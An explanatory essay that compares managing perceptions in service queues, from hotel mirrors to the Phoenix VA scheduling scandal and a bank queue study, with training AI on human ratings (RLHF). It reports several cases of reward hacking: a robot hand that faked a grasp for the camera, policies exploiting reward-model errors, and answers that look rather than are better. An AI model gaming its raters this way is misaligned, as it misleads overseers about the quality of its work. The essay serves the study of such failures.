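# Managing perceptions instead of outcomes: what waiting lines show about AI trained on human approval

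## Outcomes, experiences and approval

Perception management is the practice of changing how an outcome feels or seems to people without changing the outcome itself. Service businesses have done this for decades, most visibly in queues, where waits of the same length can draw more or fewer complaints depending on the conditions in which people wait. Something similar can happen in artificial intelligence, because developers train many AI systems partly on human approval. People rate a system's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more frequent. Approval usually rises when the answers get better, but it can also rise when they only look better. Pursuing satisfaction may therefore improve the result or only the impression of it, both for a restaurant manager paid on satisfaction scores and for a language model trained on ratings.

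### Satisfaction as a difference

The management writer David Maister gave the service version of the problem its best-known form. Maister (1985), in *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, observed that the mathematics of queues dealt with objective matters, such as how an extra server changes the average wait, and that hardly anyone had written about what waiting is like. He proposed a "law of service":

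S = P − E

Here S is the customer's satisfaction, P is what the customer perceives and E is what the customer expected. Maister attached no units to these terms, and the formula is easier to defend as a claim about direction than as a measurement. For illustration, suppose a diner scores speed of service out of ten. She expected a 7 and perceived a 5, so S = 5 − 7 = −2, and she is dissatisfied. The restaurant can raise S to +1 in three ways. It can hire another cook, so that the food comes sooner and P rises to 8. It can hang something interesting on the walls, so that the same wait feels like an 8. Or it can warn her at the door of a long delay, so that E falls to 4 while P stays at 5. S is +1 in each case, so a manager who sees only S cannot tell which change the restaurant made.

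The actual wait has no term of its own in the formula and affects satisfaction only through P. Maister acknowledged that perception and expectation are both psychological, and wrote that only "in a benevolent world" will they have some connection to reality. He concluded that managers should attend to what was done for the client, what the client perceived and what the client expected, and that they can manage all three. He gave the example of a hotel group that managed perception by putting up mirrors where guests waited for lifts. Restaurants manage expectation by quoting a longer wait than they foresee, so that people who agree to it are pleased to sit down early. He also thought that the first minutes of a service influence how customers experience the rest of it. If so, a customer's rating of a meal partly reflects the wait for a table.

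P conflates the experience of the wait, such as boredom, anxiety, comfort or company, with beliefs about the outcome, such as how many minutes the person thinks have passed. Suppose a traveller waits twenty minutes for a train. Whether she is bored or absorbed in a novel, she may know from the station clock that she waited twenty minutes. If the clock has stopped, she may believe she waited twelve. The actual wait is the same in each case. Everyday speech blurs the difference between experience and belief, since "it took forever" is usually a complaint about boredom, not an estimate. *How disconfirmation, perception and actual waiting times impact customer satisfaction* (1998), a study of a fast-food setting, makes some of these distinctions by treating the actual wait, the perceived wait and the gap between expectation and perception as separate influences on satisfaction.

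The separation matters because experience is part of what customers pay for. Maister quoted the line "Products are consumed, services are experienced". Darden, the business school of the University of Virginia, describes restaurants that text people when a table is free, so that they can shop or socialise in the meantime. The table comes no sooner, but someone who spends the wait with friends loses less than someone who spends it watching the door, and that gain is real. True information can also make a wait better. In another of Maister's examples, a patient who hears that the doctor is running thirty minutes late is annoyed at first and then settles down, whereas one who hears "soon" stays on edge throughout.

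A false belief is another matter, even when it is a comfortable one. Maister's own case is the pilot who keeps announcing "only a few more minutes", and he objected that such passengers "are not being dealt with honestly". People act on what they believe about a wait: they stay or leave, ring ahead, go and eat. A wrong estimate can cost them something that a dull half-hour does not. (Whether anyone has deceived them is a further question, since people also form false beliefs that nobody intended.)

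Most of Maister's essay is a list of propositions about what affects how people respond to waiting. Jones and Peppiatt (1996), in *Managing perceptions of waiting times in service queues*, count eight. Waits feel shorter when people have something to do. People want to get started, so waiting before a service begins feels longer than waiting during it. Waits also feel longer when people are anxious, don't know how long they will wait, get no explanation or think the wait is unfair. People will wait longer for something they value more. Waiting alone feels longer than waiting in a group. Maister offered these as hypotheses for others to test. The one about value concerns how much waiting people tolerate, not how long they think it lasted. None of them is about shortening the wait. Maister (2006), in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, described the topic as making a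 wait "more acceptable or palatable".

People usually give ratings after the event, from memory. Norman (2008), in another essay titled *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, updated Maister's list and ended it with the principle that the memory of an event matters more than the experience. If Norman is right, a satisfaction survey records what people remember of how they felt about what they noticed, which is only indirectly related to how long they waited.

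### How training on human approval works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses a score of this kind to train AI systems, mostly language models, which take some text and predict what comes next, one fragment (a "token") at a time. After its first training, on a vast quantity of web text, a model does little more than continue the text it is given. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. A model that had been through RLHF and related training answered in two sentences.

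The standard method for RLHF dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. Before RLHF itself begins, developers show the model about ten thousand examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it to reply at all.

1. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, say which answer is better. Comparing is easier than writing a good answer from scratch, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook for newcomers, adds that comparisons get round the inconsistency of scores that people assign directly.
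3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model's policy (the rule by which it chooses each token) so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers use a reward model because people don't have time to judge everything a system does in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early source for the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems on video games and simulated robot movement while people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final training step.

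The arithmetic of the third step is short. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every answer changes nothing. The formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each answer has an underlying strength that people's choices reflect imperfectly. That is a generous assumption about people, whose feedback Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous" in a statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

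The fourth step adjusts the model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The larger the penalty developers set, the closer the model stays to its earlier behaviour, even when changing more would earn a higher reward. In this basic form of the procedure, no step after the rater's choice checks whether the answer was good.

### Where a rating and an outcome come apart

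A rating is a measurable proxy for what developers want, which is useful and correct answers. The reward model's score is in turn a proxy for the rating. Proxies are unavoidable and often work well, but optimising for them can make them unreliable. This is Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert writes that in RLHF the reward usually keeps rising, while real quality rises with it for a time, peaks and then declines. He distinguishes this from a model memorising its training examples. The model does get better at earning the reward, but the reward only approximates what developers want.

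The first gap arises because raters see an answer but seldom its consequences. Someone comparing two pieces of medical advice, for example, reads both without following either. Raters therefore judge what they believe the outcome would be, and a system can earn approval by influencing that belief. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the example of a robot hand that earned approval by appearing, from the camera's position, to grasp an object when it wasn't. The comparison is also relative. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often just the least bad of those offered, and every answer in the set may be wrong.

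Raters also respond to the experience of reading. Lambert imagines a user who panics about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another gives similar advice, but also acknowledges the stress and suggests picking the one or two points that matter most. Preferring the second reply is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to prefer a comfortable waiting room. But the rater's single choice has to reflect whether the advice is sound, whether it is pleasant to read, and whether it seems sound. These occasionally conflict. Lambert notes that a user who wants answers sooner may still think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. A shorter wait can therefore lower the rating.

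Other gaps come from errors in the reward model and have nothing to do with impressing anyone. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) reported that reward models of the time often agreed with only 60 to 75% of human choices they had not seen in training. A policy trained to score well can exploit the errors, for instance by repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score, even though no rater would admire the result. This is still a failure of the proxy, but it is no evidence that the system has learned to manage perceptions. Lambert and Calandra also criticised the working assumption that a model must be improving as long as its reward is rising, which hides both reward model errors and managed perceptions.

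### Approval as one signal among several

By 2026 developers had other sources of reward, the most important of which was the automatic check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as training in which a verification function replaces the reward model and the policy earns reward only when its answer is verifiably correct. For example, a sum must come out right, or code must pass its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that flattery has no effect on a program that runs tests, but adds that the check must match the goal. Passing tests is only a stand-in for working software, and much of what people ask of an assistant has no such check.

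Checking only correctness can also neglect the reader's experience. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was trained only with rule-based rewards. It wrote poorly and mixed languages within its answers. For its successor, R1, the developers kept the rule-based reward at the start and added training on examples and preferences at the end to improve the prose. R1-Zero's training addressed the outcome but not the experience, the reverse of the hotel's solution.

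For tasks without a right answer, developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge, often with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten items cover such things as the number of artefacts, a sense of intrigue and engaging language. Only one mentions accuracy, alongside clarity and good organisation. An AI judge that reads only the answer is in much the same position as a human rater. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats rubric scores as proxies for this reason, and reports that AI judges given the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model as it was before.

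Commercial developers combine these signals. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It had also tried using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as a signal. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. The weight of human approval in such mixtures is harder to establish. Lambert, whose book covers developments into 2026, writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

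## Reports from hotels, airports and hospitals

Four stories have done much to popularize the idea that managers can reduce complaints without shortening waits. They describe mirrors beside hotel lifts, a longer walk to an airport's baggage carousel, a nurse who greets patients at a clinic, and restaurants that quote longer waits than they expect. Only the clinic story comes from a writer who studied the place himself. The evidence from hospitals under waiting-time targets is much better, because auditors and economists later examined their records. But hospital staff produced the waiting-time figures for officials, not for the people waiting.

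### Mirrors beside the lifts

Maister took the mirror story from a textbook, *Management of Service Operations* (1979), by Sasser, Olsen and Wyckoff. Guests of a "well-known hotel group" complained that the lifts took too long. After an analysis of the service, someone suggested putting mirrors near where guests waited. Guests checked their appearance, and complaints fell substantially, although the lifts took as long as before.

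Other writers set the story elsewhere. Russell Ackoff, an American operations researcher, set it in an office building. In his version, reproduced in Syscoi's *Ackoff’s lift and Rory Sutherland’s fantasy* (2020), engineers considered extra lifts, faster lifts and computer controls, found none satisfactory and declared the problem unsolvable. A young psychologist in the personnel department decided that the trouble was boredom and proposed mirrors. Signal v. Noise's *Defining the problem of elevator waiting times* (2008) reprints a version from the book *Turning Learning Right Side Up*, in which the building is in New York, several tenants are threatening to break their leases, and the engineers object that the building is too old to justify the expense. In Joel on Software's *More about elevators* (2007), a reader places the mirrors in a San Francisco hotel and credits a company the hotel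 had hired to optimise its lifts.

The textbook has the earliest printed version of these. A reader commenting on the Signal v. Noise post remembered the story from Edward de Bono's work on lateral thinking in the late 1960s, and another had heard that the hero was a mirror salesman. According to a 2010 column from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, nobody knows who the young analyst was, though some people suspect one of Ackoff's students. Several buildings may have tried the same thing, but none of these versions includes the building's name, the date of the change or the number of complaints before and after.

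The versions also differ on how the mirrors affected people. In the textbook's account, the outcome stayed the same but the experience improved, and nothing suggests that guests thought the lifts had become faster. Ackoff added that some of the tenants who had complained congratulated management on the improvement. If they meant the speed of the lifts, they had come to believe something false, although nobody had told them anything untrue. Complaints could fall in either case, so a fall doesn't show whether people were less bored or mistaken about the time.

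### The walk to the carousel

*Why Waiting Is Torture*, an August 2012 opinion piece by Alex Stone in The New York Times, opens with executives at a Houston airport who were receiving too many complaints about baggage claim. They first added baggage handlers to the shift. The average wait fell to eight minutes, within industry benchmarks, but the complaints continued. The executives then found that passengers spent one minute walking to baggage claim and seven minutes standing there. So the airport moved the arrival gates away from the main terminal and sent the bags to the outermost carousel. Passengers walked six times as long, and complaints dropped almost to zero.

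Before the change, passengers spent seven of their eight minutes standing, or about 88% of the time. If the bags still took eight minutes, a six-minute walk would leave two minutes at the carousel, or 25%. Stone gave no total time for the new arrangement, so his account does not show whether the bags arrived as quickly as before. The usual reading assumes that they did, and that only the experience of the wait changed. Stone also did not describe how long passengers thought they had waited. Travellers with only hand luggage were presumably worse off, since they had to walk for five more minutes and had no bag to collect.

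Retellings differ on most of the details. In Olson Zaltman's *Lines, Lines, Everywhere Lines*, the airport is Hobby, the smaller of Houston's two, and it moved the baggage area instead of the gates. Matador Network's *This Is Why Your Baggage Claim Is Always in the Farthest Part* (2026) places the story at the larger airport, George Bush Intercontinental, and describes other variants, including one in which anyone who wanted to complain faced a twelve-minute round trip. Matador asked the airport and several airlines whether the story was accurate but had received no reply by publication.

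That variant suggests a less flattering explanation. Complaints can fall because people have less to complain about, or because complaining has become more trouble.

The travel blogger Kurheg, in *The Sneaky Way This Texas Airport Ended Passengers’ Complaints About Long Waits*, searched for any account from before 2012 and found none. She believed the story anyway, because she thought nobody would make up something so specific, but specific numbers are weak evidence when they differ in each retelling. Larson (1987) had in fact told the story in *Perspectives on Queues*, 25 years before Stone. Larson, an operations researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arguing that fairness and surroundings may influence attitudes to a queue more than its length does. His paper makes it unlikely that a columnist invented the episode in 2012, but it doesn't include the airport's complaint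 records.

### The clinic and the restaurant

The clinic story is better sourced, because Maister studied the clinic himself. It was a walk-in practice that began having a nurse meet every patient first. The nurse took the patient's name and symptoms and decided whether they should see a nurse practitioner or a doctor, a procedure known as triage. This did not change how long patients waited for treatment, yet in surveys they were pleased with the "reduced waiting times". Maister thought patients felt they were now in the clinic's system and no longer worried about being forgotten.

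Whether those patients were wrong depends on how they understood the question. Someone who arrives at ten, meets the triage nurse at five past and sees a doctor at eleven has waited an hour for the doctor but five minutes for the first professional contact. If the survey asked only about "waiting", a patient could truthfully report a shorter wait than before. Maister gave neither the wording nor the numbers. The nurse may also have changed the outcome, for example by noticing someone who needed urgent care, in which case the clinic is not a pure example of perception management. Maister's interpretation was that the patients were less anxious, and some of them may also have misjudged the time.

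The story of restaurants padding their wait estimates also comes from the textbook by Sasser and his co-authors. Maister put the idea to restaurant servers, who always agreed with it. One waiter told him that guests who sit down in a good mood are easy to keep happy, while those who sit down disgruntled look for something to criticise. The servers spoke from experience, but nobody in the account compared guests given padded estimates with guests given accurate ones.

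A restaurant can directly change what guests believe about their wait by padding its estimates. Suppose a host expects a table in twenty minutes and says thirty-five. A guest who stays waits the same twenty minutes and is pleasantly surprised. A guest who would have accepted twenty minutes but not thirty-five leaves without a table he wanted, and the restaurant never learns his opinion because only seated guests fill in its survey. Padding can therefore raise average satisfaction partly by sending away the least patient customers. But it is not always misleading. If waits average twenty minutes but sometimes reach thirty-five, "up to thirty-five" is cautious and accurate.

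None of the four cases has a control group or published data, and complaints might have fallen anyway. Managers tend to act when complaints are unusually high, and such peaks often subside on their own. At Houston, the extra baggage handlers had already shortened the actual wait, and passengers who remembered the old delays may have needed time to notice. Selection is probably a larger problem, because people don't retell stories about hotels where mirrors made no difference. The cases are good evidence that managers have long believed in perception management, and they make its mechanisms easy to picture, but estimating the size of the effects requires controlled tests of perceived time.

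### Phoenix and the fourteen-day goal

A hotel guest judges her own wait, but a health ministry or head office judges other people's waits, using figures that hospital staff have entered. It is in a similar position to the rater in RLHF, who sees an answer but rarely its consequences. Managing such an overseer's perceptions does nothing for the patient, who still knows she is waiting.

In 2013 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces, expected its hospitals to see new primary care patients within 14 days. In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments at the VA's hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, and the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, expanded a review already under way. The VA Office of Inspector General published an interim report, *Review of Patient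 Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), in May and a final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), in August. In both, the office compared the hospital's figures with waits that reviewers had reconstructed from patients' records.

| Measure | Hospital's figure | Reconstructed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 226 new primary care patients, financial year 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |
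| Share of those 226 who waited more than 14 days | 43% | about 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | about 16% |
| All primary care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted, June to August 2013 | 86% | about 59% |

For the August and summer samples, the reviewers counted waiting time from the earliest sign in the records that a patient wanted care. Those samples included only completed appointments, so they left out veterans who were still waiting. However, at least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some care from the hospital while they waited, for instance in the emergency department.

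The gap came from when the VA started counting. For a new patient, the recorded wait began when a scheduler created an appointment or put the patient on the official electronic list. Suppose a veteran rang on 1 March, a clerk printed his details and left them in a drawer until 20 April, and a scheduler then booked him for 30 April. The computer would record a wait of ten days, although he had waited 60. The reviewers asked 55 staff about such printouts, and 28 had made or received them. Staff kept them for days or weeks, and one scheduler let them build up for two or three months. They destroyed the printouts after entering the names, so the reviewers could not work out how long those veterans had waited.

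For an established patient, the recorded wait ran from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. Schedulers were supposed to ask for that date before looking at what was free, but many looked first. If a veteran wanted 1 May and the next opening was 12 June, the scheduler offered 12 June, the veteran accepted it, and the scheduler entered 12 June as the desired date, so a wait of 42 days was recorded as zero. Of 40 schedulers and supervisors in primary care, 30 told the reviewers that they based the desired date on availability, and ten of those said someone had taught them to. In hospital records for 2013, 66% of established patients in primary care had a wait of exactly zero days.

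Many patients were missing from the official list. In its interim report, the VA Office of Inspector General counted about 1,400 veterans on the list and another 1,700 who were waiting but not on it. About 1,100 of those 1,700 had asked for an appointment when they enrolled, about 400 had called the hospital's helpline, and about 200 had referrals from departments such as mental health. By August the number missing had risen to more than 3,500. In response to the interim findings, VA officials contacted over 5,000 veterans in Phoenix to speed up their care. The day after the interim report came out, the hospital asked the VA's Health Resource Center to contact veterans who were waiting for care. The centre identified 2,881 people to call, of whom 11 needed crisis or emergency services and 146 asked for an appointment within a week.

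The evidence on deaths is less conclusive than the original allegation. The reviewers examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 cases of clinically significant delay. Six of those patients had died, but the reviewers wrote that they could not conclusively assert that the lack of timely care had caused the deaths.

### How the figures improved

The hospital's director had made access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal", and managers put up posters showing each clinic's progress. In her self-assessment for 2013 she claimed "tremendous improvement", and she received a pay rise and an award of $8,495, both of which the VA later took back. Part of the doctors' performance pay depended on a measure of access. A doctor in the VA's Pacific Islands system asked how Phoenix had cut waits for new patients from 238 days to 7. A Phoenix doctor passed the question to a colleague and added,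 "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?"

Some staff objected at the time. The hospital started counting a veteran's wait only when someone created an appointment. When the director's office announced its progress in July 2013, a program analyst replied the same day that veterans were waiting six to twenty weeks for anyone to create one. An ethics meeting recommended that the hospital publish the number of people on the waiting list alongside its successes, but the hospital did not fully do so.

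The same Phoenix doctor had noticed that the 14-day figure could get worse when the service got better. Clerks were so far behind with the waiting list that they were filling only the appointments in the next month or so. Since the VA counted each wait from the day of booking, most of the waits it recorded were short. When the clerks caught up and booked further ahead, more veterans had appointments, but the share of new patients seen within 14 days fell from 50% to 35%.

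The VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017) drew on 292 interviews, many conducted jointly with the FBI, and found no evidence of a coordinated scheme by management and no secret list. Low-level scheduling staff had manipulated dates from about autumn 2012 until May 2014, for reasons that included a confusing measure, poor training, miscommunication with their supervisors and habits common across the VA. The investigators treated the missing patients as a separate problem, which they blamed on a badly run introduction of the electronic list. One overworked supervisor had left weeks of emails unopened, not knowing that the attachments contained about 600 requests for appointments. A software fault had also stopped 1,046 entries on the Phoenix list from reaching the VA's national system for almost a year.

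They also played down the financial motive, calculating that waiting times made up roughly a tenth of the director's rating. This seems to conflict with the 2014 review, in which the VA Office of Inspector General found that executives knew their staff were using improper scheduling practices and that some schedulers had changed dates because they felt pressure to meet the goals. Both findings can be true, because a goal can dominate a clerk's working day even if it barely affects the director's bonus, and managers can tolerate a practice they never ordered. One scheduler told investigators that she was not allowed to take a veteran off the waiting list unless she found an appointment within two weeks.

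The way supervisors corrected errors may explain how the figures came to look so good without anyone planning it. They gave schedulers a report of appointments with recorded waits of more than 14 days and told them to check those entries for mistakes. Some of the long waits probably were mistakes. But nobody had a matching report of suspiciously short waits, so errors that made the hospital look bad were likely to be noticed, while errors that made it look good stayed in the data. Even if every scheduler had been honest, the average recorded wait would have drifted downwards. Eleven of the 34 staff who knew about the report said they had "fixed" appointments on it or been told to, usually by rebooking the same slot with a later desired date.

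This matters for the comparison with trained AI systems because it shows that a measure can reward false impressions without anyone intending to create them. People only need to keep whatever raises the score and investigate whatever lowers it.

By August 2014 the inspector general had opened investigations at 93 VA sites and had already confirmed that manipulation of waiting times was widespread, not just in Phoenix. At one site, investigators found that managers had told schedulers to cancel and rebook appointments to make waits look shorter.

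### England's four-hour target

In England, similar pressure appears to have done patients some good. In the early 2000s the government told hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge emergency department patients within four hours of arrival. Recorded waits fell sharply, and researchers disagreed about how to interpret the fall.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, argued that targets in English health care gave managers strong reasons to game the figures and that the government had made little effort to find out how often they did. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Bevan and Hood accepted that reported performance had improved a great deal, but complained that nobody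 could tell from the reports how much of the improvement was genuine.

Extra staff do shorten waits for the patients who come that week, so the recorded figure is accurate but a poor guide to the rest of the year. Keeping an ambulance outside instead moves part of the wait to a place where the hospital doesn't time it, much as the printouts did in Phoenix.

Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked elsewhere in hospitals' data for signs of widespread gaming, such as neglecting other work or manipulating the measure to meet the target. They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful side effects they tested for. This seriously challenges the view that the target mainly produced gaming. It does not contradict the individual incidents that Bevan and Hood described, since a few hospitals could misbehave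 without much effect on the national pattern.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye looked at individual patients and found that an unusually large number left emergency departments just before the four-hour mark. They used the rest of the distribution to estimate how long patients would have stayed without a deadline, and compared that with how long they actually stayed. They concluded that the target had shortened waits for the patients it affected. It had also led doctors to treat those patients more intensively in the emergency department and admit more of them to hospital. Fewer of them died, and after comparing different types of patient and levels of crowding, the economists attributed this more to the shorter waits than to the extra admissions.

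The cluster before four hours would not settle the argument by itself, because staff might have worked faster as the deadline approached, admitted people mainly to stop the clock, or written down an earlier time. Deaths are better evidence because staff could not prevent them by changing the recorded wait. The estimate still depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the target. It is also compatible with some of Bevan and Hood's concerns, since a target can distort decisions and still help patients on balance.

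Phoenix and the English emergency departments differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause, but control over the clock is plausibly part of the explanation. In England the clock started when a patient arrived, which other people could see, and staff could delay it only by keeping the patient outside the building. In Phoenix it started when an employee typed an entry, possibly weeks after the veteran had asked for care, and a later entry could replace the original dates.

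Independent checking probably mattered too, although auditors alone were clearly not enough. The VA's inspector general had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005. The department relied on hospitals to certify their own compliance. Phoenix certified every year that its schedulers checked the list of newly enrolled patients daily, but the hospital did not use that list to book appointments. For the 2013 financial year, the VA waived the certification and instead asked hospital directors to complete a checklist, with a plan for correcting anything that did not meet the rules.

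Staff also need a way to produce the real improvement. Phoenix had a growing number of veterans to treat and little room to build. In the autumn of 2013 it had about 23 fewer scheduling staff than before, and appointments went unfilled because nobody had time to book them. Schedulers could not add appointments or hire colleagues, but they could change the desired date. Not all of the effort there went into the figures, though. According to the doctor who explained the falling 14-day score, primary care had tripled its daily appointments for new patients.

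## Experiments on how long a wait feels

*Improving Customer Satisfaction Through the Management of Perceptions of Waiting* (Katz and Martin, 1989) measured both how long customers at a busy Bank of Boston branch waited and how long they thought they had waited. The stories about mirrors and baggage carousels never give both times for the same person. The study was a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supervised by Richard Larson, who had published the Houston airport story two years earlier. Its results became well known through a 1991 article by Katz, Larson and Larson in the *Sloan Management Review*. People often cite them as proof that managing perceptions works, but the detailed figures in the thesis support a narrower conclusion.

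### The newsboard and the clock

One video camera filmed customers joining the queue, and another filmed them leaving it for a teller. Interviewers stopped people on their way out, asked how long they thought they had waited and how satisfied they were, and noted what they looked like. At the end of the day the researchers found each person on the tape to determine the actual wait. Earlier studies had mostly compared customers' estimates with the average wait at the time, which may be far from any one customer's wait.

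The study had three phases of three days each. In the first, the researchers changed nothing. In the second, electronic boards above the tellers showed news, sport and advertisements for the bank. In the third, a clock at the entrance to the queue displayed the expected wait in minutes. The researchers interviewed 324 customers and analysed 277 of the interviews, leaving out 14 people who hadn't noticed the boards and 33 who hadn't noticed the time on the clock. On average, these 277 customers waited 4.2 minutes but thought they had waited 5.1.

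The branch was busier in some phases than in others, so the fairest comparison is between customers with similar waits. These are the averages for people who waited four to twelve minutes:

| | No change | Newsboard | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 22 | 53 | 32 |
| Actual wait | 6.7 min | 6.5 min | 6.9 min |
| Perceived wait | 7.7 min | 7.7 min | 6.7 min |
| How interesting the wait was, out of 10 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
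| Satisfaction that day, out of 10 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 |

The newsboard made the wait more interesting but didn't change how long people thought it was. If the board had no effect, chance would produce a difference in interest this large only about 2% of the time. With the clock, the average estimate of the wait went from a minute too long to slightly too short. With so few customers, though, chance could produce a change this sizeable about 15% of the time. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on satisfaction, although according to the thesis abstract, distractions tend to increase it.

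So the best-known experiment on managing perceptions doesn't clearly show an illusion. The newsboard improved the experience of waiting, and the clock, if it had any effect, made people's beliefs more accurate.

The study could easily have missed a real effect on satisfaction. Customers already rated the branch 9.1 out of 10 on average, and 64% gave it a ten. In the week the interviews began, the bank also installed flashing lights that directed people to free tellers, which shortened the queue and gave everyone something to look at. Leaving out the people who ignored the clock is also a problem, because the control group still included such customers, and people who notice clocks may be better at judging time anyway.

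The correlations across all 277 customers are more informative. Satisfaction was lower when waits were longer, but the relationship was slightly stronger for the actual wait (−0.24) than for the perceived wait (−0.18), where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. The amount by which people overestimated their wait had almost no relationship with satisfaction (0.03). A separate rating of the wait from "short" to "long" correlated somewhat more strongly with satisfaction (−0.32) than either the actual or the perceived minutes. These correlations are all weak, and the differences between them may be noise, but how people felt about the wait seems to have mattered at least as much as how many minutes they thought it lasted. Larson told the Los Angeles Times, in *‘Wait Watchers’ Trying to Take Stress Out of Standing in Line* (1991), that for customer satisfaction "perception is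 reality". His students' data fit that claim only if "perception" includes the feeling of a wait as well as the estimate.

The clock had some effects that nobody had planned. It tended to show too long a wait. The line that Katz and Martin fitted to its readings was

displayed wait = 0.92 + 0.95 × actual wait

so a customer who went on to wait five minutes would typically have seen a figure of about 5.7. Most people therefore "beat the clock", and the researchers noticed that they enjoyed it. This is a mild version of the restaurant's padded estimate, and it didn't raise satisfaction measurably. More people also seemed to look in, see the clock and leave, although the researchers didn't count them. Larson suspected that the display made customers more aware of the time they were wasting.

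In Britain, Jones and Peppiatt tested two of Maister's propositions on 300 members of the public at a small food shop. They compared perceived and actual waits for a control group of 100, then repeated the measurement on two more random samples of 100. Each group was much larger than the control group of 22 in the table above. Jones and Peppiatt then reconsidered Maister's list in light of their results and advised managers on bringing perceived waits closer to actual ones, as the Boston clock appears to have done.

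### The 36 percent overestimate

Articles about queues often say that people overestimate their waits by 36%. Qminder's *Why You Hate Waiting in Line* gives this as an average, while Toister Solutions' *Jedi mind tricks for reducing customer wait time* gives it as a maximum ("as much as 36 percent"). Toister credits a New York Times article, most likely Alex Stone's *Why Waiting Is Torture*. Neither blog names a study, and the origin of the number remains unknown. TechWell's *Waiting in (an Often Interminable) Line* (2012) gives a different figure, 23%, for people who get no indication of how long they will wait.

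The Boston data yield two more figures for how much customers overestimated their waits. Dividing the average perceived wait by the average actual wait gives an overestimate of 21%. Averaging each customer's percentage error gives 52%, because this method gives short waits a lot of weight. For example, if one person waits one minute and estimates two, while another waits ten and estimates ten, their average error is 50%, but their combined estimate of twelve minutes is only 9% more than the actual eleven.

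Even within this one branch, the percentage by which customers overestimated their wait varied with how long they had waited. In the control phase, those who waited less than four minutes overestimated by 98% on average, and those who waited four to twelve minutes by 18%, which was about one extra minute in both groups. Rounding probably explains some of this, since people who had waited anywhere from three to six minutes often said "five".

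*Consumer perception and evaluation of waiting time* describes a similar pattern in a more general form. The experiments in *Consumer perception and evaluation of waiting time* (2002) varied how long callers to a commercial telephone service waited, and a power function fitted their estimates best:

perceived wait = a × (actual wait)^b

When b is less than 1, doubling the wait less than doubles the estimate. With invented values of a = 1.5 and b = 0.8, a two-minute wait feels like 2.6 minutes and a ten-minute wait like 9.5, so people overestimate the short one by 30% and slightly underestimate the long one. Callers' opinions of the wait depended mainly on the gap between how long it felt and how long they considered acceptable. A longer perceived wait lowered opinions more among callers who paid about 40 US cents a minute while on hold.

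### Half a second from a progress bar

Researchers can control a wait much more precisely on a computer than in a bank. For *Rethinking the Progress Bar* (2007), Harrison, Amento and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of progress bars, the strips on a screen that fill up while a computer works. Every bar took 5.5 seconds to fill, but some filled steadily while others sped up, slowed down or paused. Participants said which bar in each pair felt faster, or that both felt the same. Bars that accelerated towards the end felt faster than a steady one, and bars that paused late or moved in jerks felt slower. People also tended to choose whichever bar they saw first, so the researchers varied the order.

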